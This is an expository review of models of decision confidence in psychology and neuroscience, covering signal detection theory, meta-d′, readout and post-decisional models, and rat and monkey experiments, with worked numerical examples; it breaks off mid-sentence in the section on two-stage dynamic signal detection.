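# Models of confidence: direct readout of the decision variable versus second-order inference

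## What a confidence judgement is and how its quality is measured

A confidence judgement is an estimate of how likely one's own decision is to be correct. A student who leaves an exam fairly sure of having passed is making one, as is a doctor who calls an X-ray clear but asks a colleague to take another look. Psychologists treat this ability as part of metacognition, the ability to monitor and evaluate one's own thinking, and usually study it by asking people to rate their confidence after each of several hundred answers. Animals can indicate their confidence through behaviour, such as opting out of a choice or waiting for a reward that depends on having chosen correctly (Fleming, 2023, *Metacognition and Confidence*).

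The simplest laboratory task has two possible answers. An observer watches a cloud of dots drift across a screen, many of them jittering at random, presses a key for "left" or "right", and then rates how sure they are. The key press is a first-order decision, meaning a choice about the world, and the rating is a judgement about that choice. Some internal signal must have led the observer to choose one direction over the other. The rating may be another reading of that same signal, just as one thermometer shows both whether it is freezing and by how much. Or a further process may take the choice as given and work out whether it was right.

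Existing models of confidence fall into three families. In the first, confidence is read directly from the signal that determined the choice. In the second, it also depends on evidence that arrives after the choice. In the third, it is an inference about one's own decision process. All three use signal detection theory to explain the choice itself.

### Signal detection theory

A person shown the same faint motion many times will not give the same answer every time. Signal detection theory attributes this variation to noise. Each showing produces a single number inside the observer, the internal sample, which varies around an average that depends on the stimulus. The observer compares the sample with a fixed cut-off, the criterion, and answers according to the side on which it falls.

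Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, write the motion task in a compact form that, with the noise fixed at 1, makes a convenient worked example. Let d be the true state of the world, −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward, each equally likely. The sample that drives the choice is the decision variable, X_act, and it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on d:

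X_act ~ N(d, 1)

The observer's response, a, is "right" (+1) if X_act is above 0 and "left" (−1) otherwise. On rightward trials, X_act has a mean of +1, so the observer makes an error only when noise pushes X_act more than one standard deviation below that mean. This happens on about 16% of rightward trials. The error rate is the same on leftward trials by symmetry, so the observer is correct about 84% of the time.

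The theory's measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two distributions divided by their common standard deviation. Here it is (1 − (−1))/1 = 2. An experimenter cannot see the distributions but can recover d′ from behaviour, using the share of rightward trials that get the answer "right" (the hit rate) and the share of leftward trials that get it too (the false alarm rate):

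d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the example the rates are 0.84 and 0.16, the z-values are +1 and −1, and the difference is 2.

Unlike plain accuracy, d′ separates how well someone can tell the stimuli apart from how willing they are to give one of the answers. If the experimenter pays extra for correct "right" responses and the observer moves the criterion to −0.5, hits rise to 0.93 and false alarms to 0.31. Accuracy falls to 81%, but d′ is still 2 because the observer's eyesight has not changed. This calculation assumes bell curves of equal width. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, note that signal detection theory's predictions about hits and false alarms match data well across a range of tasks.

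### Confidence as the probability of being correct

Fleming and Daw define confidence as the observer's degree of belief that the choice matched the world, given whatever internal signals are available and the response just made:

confidence = P(a = d | X_conf, a)

The new term, X_conf, is the confidence variable, the internal signal available when the observer computes confidence. It may be the same number as X_act, a noisier copy of it, or a richer signal, and the three families of models differ in how they relate X_conf to X_act.

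Confidence in this sense is easy to mix up with certainty about the stimulus, because the two are equal in a two-choice task when the response follows the evidence. Suppose the sample makes rightward motion 90% likely, but the observer's finger slips and presses "left". Certainty that the motion was rightward stays at 90%, while confidence in the response should drop to 10%. Fleming describes the contrast as one of reference frames, with certainty concerning things in the world and confidence concerning one's own action or proposition.

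Experiments can separate certainty about a stimulus from confidence in a choice about it. In a brain-imaging study by Bang and Fleming that Fleming reviews, people watched dots moving in some direction around a full circle, and only afterwards saw a boundary line and judged whether the motion had been clockwise or anticlockwise of it. A rough impression of the direction is enough when the boundary is far from it, but even a precise one may not be when the boundary is close. Activity in visual and parietal areas varied with the coherence of the dots' motion, while activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex varied with confidence in the choice, which depends on both coherence and the boundary. This suggests that the brain represents the two separately, but the evidence is limited because coherence is a feature of the stimulus and the experiment did not measure the brain's own uncertainty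 about direction.

Confidence in an answer also differs from knowing how hard the task is in general. Someone could know the task's difficulty and still have no idea which of their answers were wrong. In the worked example, every trial is equally hard, with an 84% chance of success before the dots appear, but a sample of 0.1 leaves the observer close to guessing, while a sample of 2 leaves very little doubt.

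Not everyone accepts that confidence should be defined as the probability of being correct. Fleming cites experiments in which an illusion biased people's choices and their confidence often followed the illusion. He also notes that people report confidence in choices with no correct answer, such as aesthetic preferences. The proposed replacement is the probability that one would make the same choice again if given the same problem. This seems the better definition for preferences. The case is weaker for the dots, because the experimenter knows which way they moved, and the older definition lets us say that a person whose confidence follows an illusion has misjudged their chance of being correct.

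### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence ratings can go wrong in two separate ways. They can be badly calibrated, meaning that their level doesn't match accuracy, as when only 60% of the answers someone rates at 80% are correct. A general tendency to rate too high or too low is called metacognitive bias. Ratings can also fail to separate a person's correct answers from their errors, and how well they do this is called metacognitive sensitivity.

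An observer in the worked example who reported 84% on every single trial would be perfectly calibrated and have no sensitivity whatever. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, likens this to a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day of the year. The reverse case comes from Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*: a quiz player gets 60% of the answers right, rates each correct answer at 90% and rates each error at 80%. The player is wildly overconfident. Yet anyone who knew the pattern could sort the right answers from the wrong ones without a mistake. (Fleming and Lau suggest that more varied ratings would discriminate better still, but on their own formula the player has already reached the maximum.)

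Scores that combine the two properties can mislead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error), so lower is better. It equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, which is the extent to which success rates differ between ratings. The quiz player scores 0.262. A second player who also got 60% right but rated every answer at 60% would get a better score, 0.24, even though those ratings give no information about which answers to trust.

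### The type 2 ROC curve

To measure sensitivity alone, researchers treat the confidence rating as a second detection task. The type 1 task is to tell left from right, and the type 2 task is to tell one's own correct answers from one's errors. A type 2 hit is a correct answer given with high confidence, and a type 2 false alarm is an error given with high confidence.

Suppose the observer in the worked example rates confidence by how far the sample lies from the criterion, and says "high" whenever that distance exceeds 1. Out of 1,000 trials about 841 are correct, and 500 of those get a "high". Of the 159 errors, only 23 do. The type 2 hit rate is then 0.59 and the false alarm rate 0.14, the values that Maniscalco and Lau give for an observer with these settings. A laxer or stricter standard for "high" moves both rates together:

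| Distance needed for "high" | Type 2 hit rate | Type 2 false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Plotting hits against false alarms for every possible standard for "high" confidence gives the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen error. An area of 0.5 means the ratings provide no information about accuracy. For this observer, the area is about 0.80. Changing the standard for "high" moves to a different point on the same curve, so the area does not depend on how readily someone reports high confidence.

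The d′ formula cannot replace the curve, because when it is applied to type 2 hits and false alarms, the result depends on the observer's standard for "high" confidence. It gives 1.12, 1.30 and 1.42 for the three rows of the table, which differ only in that standard. The formula assumes bell curves of equal width, and the distributions of confidence for correct answers and for errors do not have that shape.

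The area also has a drawback, since it rises when the task gets easier. Halving d′ to 1, with the same rule for confidence, lowers the area from 0.80 to about 0.66. The observer is no worse at introspection, but the weaker signal leaves less to introspect on. At d′ = 0, answers are correct only by chance, so nobody could tell the correct ones from the errors.

### Meta-d′

Maniscalco and Lau's remedy is to express metacognitive sensitivity in the units of d′. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce a real person's type 2 ROC curves. The ideal observer's choices and ratings follow signal detection theory exactly, use the same sample, and have the same relative response bias as the person's. A program estimates meta-d′ by searching for the value that makes the observed ratings most probable, treating "left" and "right" responses separately but fitting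 both at once.

Meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, so they can be compared as a ratio, meta-d′/d′, which Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings separate correct answers from errors as well as the signal behind the choice would allow. A ratio below 1 means that some of that signal was lost before the rating. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials of an observer with d′ = 2, as in the worked example, but added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sample before the rating stage. The noise did not affect the choices, so d′ was still 2, but meta-d′ was 1.07, giving a ratio of just over one half.

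A ratio above 1 implies that ratings are based on more information than the choices they are about. This can happen when some information reaches the rating but not the choice. Dayan simulated an observer with d′ = 1 whose ratings drew on a noisy copy of the decision variable and on an independent signal about the stimulus. The ratio was 1.7 when the independent signal was very noisy and 4.5 when it was much less noisy.

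The ratio bears on how much information the ratings contain, but it does not identify the mechanism that produced them. Maniscalco and Lau themselves call the measure "descriptive but not explanatory". Extra noise in the evidence lowers it, and so does a standard for "high" that drifts from trial to trial. Gains and losses of information can also cancel, so a person who receives late evidence and loses some of it to noise may have a ratio of exactly 1, the value expected if confidence were a plain reading of the decision variable.

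Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large sets of human data. Both meta-d′ and the type 2 area rose steeply as the task got easier, by more than two standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest condition. The ratio removed most of this effect but slightly overcorrected. It also rose a little when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident. With 400 trials a day, its test-retest reliability across days was only 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ratio is therefore adequate for comparing conditions within the same people, but unreliable as a measure of a fixed personal trait when taken in one sitting.

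### Four things that sound alike

Writers in this literature sometimes use terms such as "type 2", "second-order", "hierarchical" and "higher-order" interchangeably, which causes much confusion because the terms describe different things.

"Type 2" describes a task, so anyone who rates their own answers is doing a type 2 task, however they arrive at the rating. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, point out that such a rating need not rest on any representation of the decision, since a person could base it on information about the stimulus alone. They call the rating a "second-order behaviour", which is unhelpful for later readers because it makes "second-order" a description of what someone does rather than how they do it.

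Fleming and Daw use "second-order" to describe a computation in which the observer combines the confidence variable, the action taken and beliefs about their own reliability to infer whether the decision was correct. The observer could use the same form of calculation to judge another person's choice after seeing the same dots from a different position. A type 2 task does not show whether the observer makes this kind of inference.

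In a hierarchical architecture, one stage takes its input from another. Fleming and colleagues describe a two-layer neural network in which the upper network receives information about how the lower one is performing and produces confidence reports from it. But the fact that one stage feeds another shows little about what the later stage represents. The later stages of the visual system take input from the earlier ones, but they still represent edges, objects and faces rather than the earlier stages themselves.

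A state is a higher-order representation if it represents the system's own state or decision, and not only the world. Unlike "the dots are moving right", the judgement "my answer was probably wrong" is, at least on its face, about the system's own decision. Researchers dispute whether second-order inference is enough to give a state this kind of content. A good score on a type 2 task cannot settle the dispute, because meta-d′ depends only on how confidence ratings relate to stimuli and responses.

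## Confidence read directly off the decision variable

In the simplest models, called first-order readouts, X_conf and X_act are the same number. The sign of the sample determines the answer, and its distance from zero directly determines the confidence rating.

Any signal that can settle a choice also carries information about how likely that choice is to be correct, because a sample far to one side of the criterion could have come from the other stimulus only if the noise were unusually large. An observer can therefore get a useful confidence estimate from the sample's distance from the criterion, without monitoring their own thinking. This model explains why confidence tracks accuracy and why it varies between trials with identical stimuli. It also gives reason to expect confidence in animals not thought to introspect, since they too must choose on the basis of noisy signals. Fleming and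 colleagues describe a version by Adam Kepecs and Zachary Mainen that equates confidence with the evidence supporting one choice over another. Anyone proposing a further stage has to show what this model leaves unexplained.

### The readout formula

Suppose the sample has the value x, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the dots moved right, the relative frequency of samples near x is the height of the right-hand bell curve at that point, which is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²). If they moved left, it is proportional to exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²). The two directions are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the probability of rightward motion is the first height divided by the sum of both:

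P(d = 1 | x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) / [exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) + exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²)]

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator leaves 1 on top, and 1 plus a ratio of exponentials underneath. The exponent of that ratio is −[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²]/2σ². The squared terms cancel, which leaves −4x/2σ², so

P(d = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x/σ²))

In the worked example, σ is 1. A sample of 0.5 makes the exponent −1, and exp(−1) is 0.37, so the observer answers "right" with a confidence of 1/1.37, or 0.73. The heights of the curves at 0.5 give the same value. The rightward curve is 0.352 high and the leftward one is 0.130, so 352 of every 482 samples that fall there come from rightward motion.

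A sample of −0.5 gives rightward motion a probability of 0.27. The observer then answers "left", again with a confidence of 0.73. Only the distance from the criterion matters:

confidence = 1/(1 + exp(−2|x|/σ²))

A distance of 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.55, and a distance of 2 gives 0.98. Average confidence over all trials is 0.84, which matches the observer's accuracy because the observer uses the right value of σ. An observer who assumed half the true noise variance would report 0.88 for the sample of 0.5 and would be overconfident in general, but would still rank the trials in the same order of confidence.

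### A floor under confidence

The formula gives exactly 0.5 when x is 0 and more than 0.5 when x is positive, so an observer who answers "right" to every positive sample always picks the more probable direction. The same is true of "left" and negative samples. Confidence therefore ranges from 0.5 to 1, because the observer would have given the other answer if the sample had favoured it. Fleming and Daw treat error detection as confidence below 0.5, so this model cannot produce it, even though people often know at once that they have pressed the wrong key.

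The lowest possible confidence falls as the number of options increases. The probabilities of n options add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/n, and an observer who always chooses the most probable option can have a confidence anywhere from 1/n to 1. Suppose the evidence gives four possible directions probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The observer chooses the first with a confidence of 0.40, and can correctly add that the answer is probably wrong. But every alternative is less probable, so the observer would give the same answer if asked again. A rating below 50% on a multiple-choice question is therefore not evidence of a separate checking process. Better evidence would be the observer naming a different answer as more likely without having seen anything new.

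The floor also depends on an unbiased criterion. The observer from the previous section who earned extra for correct "right" responses moved the criterion to −0.5. A sample of −0.3 then leads to the answer "right", even though the formula gives rightward motion a probability of only 0.35. A plain readout therefore gives confidence below 0.5. The observer hasn't discovered a mistake, but chose the less likely answer because the bonus made it worthwhile.

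### The folded-X pattern

Experimenters usually vary the difficulty of the task. Let θ be the strength of the motion, so that the sample has mean θ on rightward trials and −θ on leftward ones. Suppose that strong and weak trials come in random order, and that the observer doesn't know θ and converts distance into confidence by the same rule on every trial. Average confidence then rises with strength on correct trials and falls with strength on errors.

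The rightward trials show why, with σ = 1 and y as the distance between the sample and the criterion. On a correct trial the sample is y, and the height of its bell curve is proportional to exp(−(y − θ)²/2). Expanding the square and dropping the factor that does not involve y leaves exp(−y²/2) × exp(θy). On an error the sample is −y, and the same steps give exp(−y²/2) × exp(−θy). Only the second factor depends on θ. As θ grows, this factor shifts weight toward large distances on correct trials and toward small distances on errors. Any confidence rating that increases with distance therefore rises with θ, on average, on correct trials and falls on errors.

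| Motion strength (θ) | Accuracy | Average distance when correct | Average distance on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When rightward motion is strong, noise seldom pushes a sample below zero, and the samples that do cross usually land just below it. Plotted against motion strength, average confidence starts at the same value for correct and error trials, then rises for correct trials and falls for errors, forming a folded X.

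A sample of 0.05 produces the same low confidence whether the motion was strong or weak and whether the answer was right or wrong. The pattern appears because the experimenter sorts trials by the strength of the motion and the correct answer, neither of which the observer knows. This sorting makes it look as if the observer sensed mistakes better on easy trials.

For some years researchers used the folded X as a signature of confidence, and took brain activity that showed it to be a correlate of confidence. But Fleming and Daw simulated all three families of models and all three produced the pattern, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Confidence falls on error trials for a different reason in their post-decisional and second-order models, where a stronger stimulus gives the observer more evidence that the answer was wrong. An experimenter could distinguish the families by observing X_conf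 itself on each trial, but behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. In a first-order readout, confidence would rise with the size of X_conf for both correct answers and errors, whereas in the other two models the relation would differ between correct answers and errors.

Finding that confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors as a task gets easier does not identify which readout an observer uses. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar and colleagues compared 60 people's ratings with seven rules for extracting confidence from a neural network's output. People's average confidence was higher in the easy condition than in the difficult one on correct trials (3.66 versus 3.39) and lower on errors (2.68 versus 2.74). All seven rules reproduced both differences, including the rule that uses the probability of being correct as confidence.

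An observer whose confidence is optimal need not show the folded X. *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) gives the example of a driver in heavy rain who has to tell whether a traffic light is red or green. The driver has an impression of the colour and can also see that it is raining. In the paper's simulations, the ideal observer likewise receives one signal about which stimulus is present and another about how easy it is to discriminate. When the second signal is reliable, optimal confidence rises with discriminability on both correct and error trials, because an observer who can tell that the view is clear has good reason to trust the answer, even when it happens to be wrong. When the second signal is mostly noise, optimal confidence shows the folded X again.

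They also examined a more exact prediction, that confidence should average 0.75 when the stimulus favours neither answer. If stimuli vary continuously and evenly over a wide range, the probability of being correct after a neutral stimulus is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so it averages 0.75. But most experiments use a handful of fixed difficulty levels, and then the average is usually not 0.75.

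People show both patterns, depending on what makes the task hard. In *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026) asked 78 people whether a striped patch or a field of moving dots was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise of a 45-degree line. Moving the tilt further from the line produced the folded X. Raising the contrast of the patch, or the share of dots moving together, increased confidence on errors too. Neural networks trained on the same tasks showed the folded X with both kinds of change. The most likely explanation is that people notice how clear a stimulus looks and let it raise their confidence, but can't easily tell that a tilt is close to the line without first judging the tilt.

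### Rats and monkeys

Kepecs, Mainen and two colleagues tested the readout in a rat experiment published in 2008. The rats learned to sort mixtures of two odours into two categories, and the experimenters made a choice harder by bringing the mixture closer to the category boundary. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* describes a similar task in a later experiment. A rat pokes its snout into a central port and smells a blend of two mirror-image forms of the same alcohol, in a ratio of 80:20, 65:35 or 55:45, with either form as the larger share. It has up to 0.7 seconds to sniff, then goes to a port on the left or right, and a correct choice earns a drop of water.

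In the 2008 experiment, the researchers recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal brain region involved in expecting rewards. Many of these neurons fired at rates that closely matched the confidence predicted by standard models of decision-making. When the reward was delayed in another version of the task, the rats were willing to wait longer if the models predicted higher confidence. Waiting uses up a rat's time, so it works as a kind of bet on having been right.

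Firing rates differed between right and wrong choices even when the mixture was the same. This does not fit the explanation that the rats had merely learned how often each mixture was rewarded, because such rats would expect the same reward after every 55:45 mixture, whether they had chosen correctly or not. The experiment therefore strongly supports the view that rats have trial-by-trial confidence, and that simple operations on the evidence are enough to produce it. It is less informative about where confidence comes from, since models of all three families can generate the same curves.

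The orbitofrontal cortex may also only receive confidence signals computed elsewhere, as Kiani and Shadlen (2009) suggested in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*. They looked for confidence signals in neurons that take part in the decision. Two monkeys watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds, waited, and then looked towards one of two targets to report the direction. A correct report earned juice and an error earned nothing. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the wait, at least half a second after the dots had gone. Looking at this "sure target" always earned juice, but only about 80% as much as a correct answer. The monkeys could not know while watching the dots whether the sure target would appear, so they had to decide on a direction every time.

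If the safe reward in the worked example is worth 0.79 of the risky one, the average ratio in the experiment, an observer who wants as much juice as possible should take it whenever confidence is below 0.79. By the readout formula, confidence is below 0.79 when the sample lies within 0.66 of the criterion. The observer then takes the safe reward on about 32% of trials, and accuracy on the rest is about 93%, compared with 84% across all trials. An observer who knew only the general difficulty of the task would gain nothing by taking the safe reward, because every trial is equally difficult and accuracy on the rest would still be 84%.

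Over 150,558 trials, the monkeys behaved like the observer with the readout. They chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they were offered the sure target and declined it, they were more accurate than on trials where it never appeared, at almost every combination of strength and duration. This difference in accuracy held even on trials that repeated exactly the same pattern of dots, so the monkeys' choices must have depended partly on something that varied inside the animal.

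Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. While a monkey deliberates, an LIP neuron fires more as evidence builds up for the target it responds to, and less as evidence builds up for the opposite one. Researchers therefore regard these firing rates as a neural form of the decision variable, as Yeung and Summerfield explain in their review *Metacognition in human decision-making*. On trials where the monkey chose the sure target, the rates had settled at an intermediate level before that target appeared. They varied too little from trial to trial for this level to be just an average of high and low rates. After the researchers subtracted the average response to each strength and direction of motion, the remaining random fluctuations in a neuron's activity still helped to predict whether the monkey would choose the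 sure target.

The monkeys might also have treated the task as a choice among three targets from the beginning. To test this, the researchers recorded 19 neurons that responded to the location of the sure target. Before this target appeared, the neurons' activity did not predict whether the animal would choose it.

Kiani and Shadlen concluded that their mechanism "removes the need to resort to metacognitive explanations" for this behaviour. That seems right for the sure-bet task, because the decision variable contains enough information to produce the choices, and a monkey could learn by trial and error which firing rates tend to lead to juice. But something else could still contribute, since the recordings are correlational and a separate system that monitored LIP would also produce choices that track its activity.

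In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, researchers used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in area MT, a visual area that responds to motion, while monkeys did the sure-bet task. Both the direction choices and the confidence shifted, although the effect wore off. This would happen if choice and confidence were read from the same decision variable, but also if a second process computed confidence from the same sensory evidence. The result therefore supports a shared input rather than a shared readout.

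Networks trained from scratch show at least that a single signal can be enough for both choice and confidence. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a neural network trained by reward on a task with a similar safe option. The network came to represent its choices and its confidence with one decision variable, and its single units behaved much like neurons in LIP.

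### Decision time

So far the sample has been a single number, but in the monkey experiment the evidence arrived over time. Kiani and Shadlen modelled the decision as a running total, v, that starts at zero. Each moment of motion pushes v up or down, with a drift in the true direction and a lot of random noise. The process ends when v reaches an upper or lower bound or when the dots disappear, and the sign of v determines the answer.

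If every trial were equally hard, confidence would depend on v alone. When strong and weak trials are mixed, it also depends on the time taken, because a total that builds up quickly probably came from strong motion, which provides more trustworthy evidence. Suppose the drift is either 0.5 or 2 units per second, equally often, and the jitter adds a variance of 1 per second. If v reaches 1 after half a second, the answer has an 87% chance of being correct. If v takes two seconds to reach 1, the chance is 75%. Both figures again come from Bayes' rule, with the probabilities summed over the possible motion strengths.

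Elapsed time matters most when people answer as soon as they are ready. Every decision then ends with the running total, v, at the height of the bound. Confidence read from v alone would therefore be the same for every answer, so differences in confidence come from elapsed time.

Kiani and Shadlen fitted this model, which has three free parameters, to the monkeys' accuracy when there was no sure target and to how often they chose the sure target when there was one. They then used the same parameters to predict accuracy on trials where the monkeys declined the sure target, and the predictions accounted for 95% of the variance. This is the best quantitative evidence for the readout in animals, and a separate monitoring process would seem to add little to the explanation.

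The model stretches the original definition slightly because it makes confidence a function of two quantities, accumulated evidence and elapsed time. But both are part of the decision process, and neither requires the animal to represent its own choice as right or wrong. The neurons may also carry information beyond these two quantities. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded many LIP neurons at once while monkeys answered in their own time. Shortly before the report, neurons responding to one of the targets carried information about whether the choice was correct, which the researchers found surprising. A model in which every decision ends at exactly the same level cannot account for this information.

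### Probability or raw evidence

Researchers who accept that confidence comes from the decision variable disagree about what people do with it. According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, people accurately compute the probability that their answer is correct, using the right values for the noise and the strength of the stimulus. In the main alternative, people place cut-offs directly on the evidence without computing probabilities, so that a distance beyond 1 might count as fairly sure and a distance beyond 2 as very sure. *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) calls this alternative confidence in raw evidence space.

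The simplest experiments cannot show whether confidence is based on distance or probability. In the worked example, an observer who says "high" when the distance exceeds 1 behaves exactly like one who says "high" when the probability exceeds 0.88, because the formula converts distance into probability. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Aitchison, Bang and colleagues, 2015) shows that whenever the evidence is a single number, any rule that preserves its order can fit the ratings equally well.

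One experiment gave people two signals on each trial. They saw two brief displays of six striped patches and said which display contained a single patch with slightly higher contrast. Their confidence could reflect the difference between the two signals, the strength of the signal from the chosen display alone, or the probability of being correct given both signals. These rules rank some pairs of signals differently. For example, if the displays gave signals of 0.10 and 0.15 on one trial and 0 and 0.05 on another, the difference would be the same on both trials, but the chosen signal would be three times as strong on the first.

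Eleven people chose and then rated their confidence, and the Bayesian rule described them best by a wide margin. Another fifteen indicated choice and confidence together on a single scale, and they were about equally likely to follow the Bayesian rule or the strength of the chosen signal. The rule based on the difference did worst in both groups. The groups were small, and everyone learned after each trial whether they were correct, which may have helped them match their ratings to their success rate. Still, of these studies, this one supports the Bayesian hypothesis most strongly.

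Most later comparisons have reached the opposite conclusion. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, used two categorisation tasks, one in which the categories had different averages and one in which they had the same average but one was more spread out. People took their perceptual uncertainty into account, but not as Bayes' rule prescribes. Simpler rules that adjusted the cut-offs for uncertainty described their responses better.

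Xue and colleagues tested the hypothesis with one-dimensional evidence by varying the difficulty. In the readout formula, the logarithm of the odds of being correct equals d′ times the distance when the noise is 1. A cut-off at a distance of 1 corresponds to odds of 1.6 to 1 when d′ is 0.5, 2.7 to 1 when it is 1, and 7.4 to 1 when it is 2. Someone who wants "high" always to mean odds of 2.7 to 1 has to move the cut-off from 2 on the hard trials to 1 and then to 0.5 as the task gets easier, while someone who uses raw evidence keeps the same cut-off at every difficulty.

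They first reanalysed data from 20 people who had each judged the tilt of a pattern 2,800 times at three levels of contrast. Between the hardest and easiest levels, the cut-offs moved little when measured as distances and a lot when measured as odds, averaging 0.09 and 0.44 on an index where 0 means no change. They also fitted eight versions each of the raw-evidence and Bayesian models, with and without random lapses, extra noise in the ratings and symmetrical cut-offs. Every raw-evidence model beat its Bayesian counterpart, and the best raw-evidence model beat the best Bayesian one for all 20 people.

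Taken alone, this result is weaker evidence against the Bayesian account than it seems, because participants weren't told how hard each trial was, and a Bayesian who doesn't know the difficulty has to use the same cut-offs for every trial. Xue and colleagues therefore ran two new experiments, one that announced the difficulty before each trial and one that kept it constant for 120 trials at a time. Participants still barely moved their cut-offs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were calculating probabilities correctly.

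A defender of the Bayesian hypothesis can take the weaker position that people apply Bayes' rule to mistaken or incomplete beliefs about the task. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao do this in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence and its deviations*, and their model accounts for monkeys' choices and sure bets, including cases where confidence does not match accuracy. The position is reasonable but harder to test, because enough freedom in choosing the beliefs can make almost any behaviour look Bayesian. It also doesn't always explain the data best. *Modality independent or modality specific* tested Bayesian models that allowed for inaccurate beliefs about the categories in visual and auditory tasks, but models that used the strength of the evidence, scaled by its uncertainty, still did better for every participant.

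Confidence also departs from the probability of being correct in tasks with three options. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on one trial, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 on another. Bayesian confidence is the same on both trials, because the chosen answer is equally likely to be correct. Li and Ma, in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, found that people's ratings instead followed the gap between the two leading options, which is 0.05 on the first trial and 0.25 on the second. People do seem to use probabilities here, but they don't report the probability of being correct.

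Other models have outperformed the strict hypothesis in most of these comparisons, and no single rule has performed best in all of them. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, asked people whether the centre of a cloud of dots was left or right of the middle of the screen, and after every two answers asked which they trusted more. Most people appeared either to use the distance from the criterion, scaled by the uncertainty, or to combine visible cues, such as the number and spread of the dots, without using the decision process. When the same pairs of stimuli were repeated, people agreed with their earlier confidence judgements more often than the best model of their behaviour predicted, so even that model left out something systematic.

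Of the candidates, evidence strength with a rough allowance for uncertainty fits the widest range of results. Fixed cut-offs on a single scale of evidence are too simple. With constant noise they always produce the folded X, in which stronger stimuli lower confidence on errors, but Xue, Fung and Rahnev found that higher contrast raises confidence on errors as well. These results do little damage to the general idea of a readout, since reading out evidence is even simpler than reading out probability. A readout has more trouble explaining people's use of visible cues. The number of dots in a cloud does not favour left or right, so it has no place in a decision variable whose sign determines the answer. Yet it affects how sure people are, which means that for those people X_conf contains something that X_act does not.

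## Confidence from evidence that arrives after the decision

In post-decisional models, observers base their confidence on the signal at the time they give the rating. Someone who has just pressed "right" may keep thinking about the dots for another second before rating their confidence. They read the signal in the same way as before, but it may have changed during that second and can end up on the opposite side of the criterion from their answer. The extra evidence may come from a stimulus that is still on the screen, from a memory of it, or from input that had reached the eye but that the brain was still processing when the observer answered.

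Fleming and Daw write the simplest version as a sum:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

Here X_new is a second sample with the same distribution as the first, N(d, σ²), and its own independent noise. The sum therefore has a mean of 2d and a variance of 2σ². The exponent in the readout formula is proportional to the mean times the sample, divided by the variance. The mean and the variance have both doubled, so the formula still holds, with the sum in place of the single sample:

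P(d = 1 | X_conf) = 1/(1 + exp(−2X_conf/σ²))

In the worked example, a first sample of 0.5 led the observer to answer "right" with a confidence of 0.73. If the second sample is −1.2, the sum is −0.7. With σ = 1, the probability of rightward motion, and therefore confidence in "right", drops to 1/(1 + exp(1.4)), or about 0.20. The observer now thinks "left" is about four times as likely as "right". If the dots were moving left, the observer has detected an error without outside feedback, which a plain readout with an unbiased criterion cannot do.

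The second sample can also mislead. Over 1,000 trials, the observer makes about 159 errors, and confidence falls below 0.5 on 107 of them. It also falls below 0.5 on 27 of the 841 correct answers. If the observer could switch answers on all 134 of these trials, accuracy would rise from 84% to 92%.

### Two-stage dynamic signal detection

The best-known model of this kind, two-stage dynamic signal detection (2DSD; Pleskac and Busemeyer, 2010), treats the evidence as a continuous stream. Moran, Teodorescu and Usher (2015) explain how it works in *Post choice information integration as a causal determinant of confidence*. In the first stage, a running total L, like the one in Kiani and Shadlen's model, accumulates until it hits an upper or lower bound at time t_D. In the second stage, L keeps accumulating for a further interval τ, with the same drift and jitter. The observer then compares L(t_D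 + τ) with a series of cut-offs, and the more cut-offs the total has passed in favour of the chosen answer, the higher the confidence rating.

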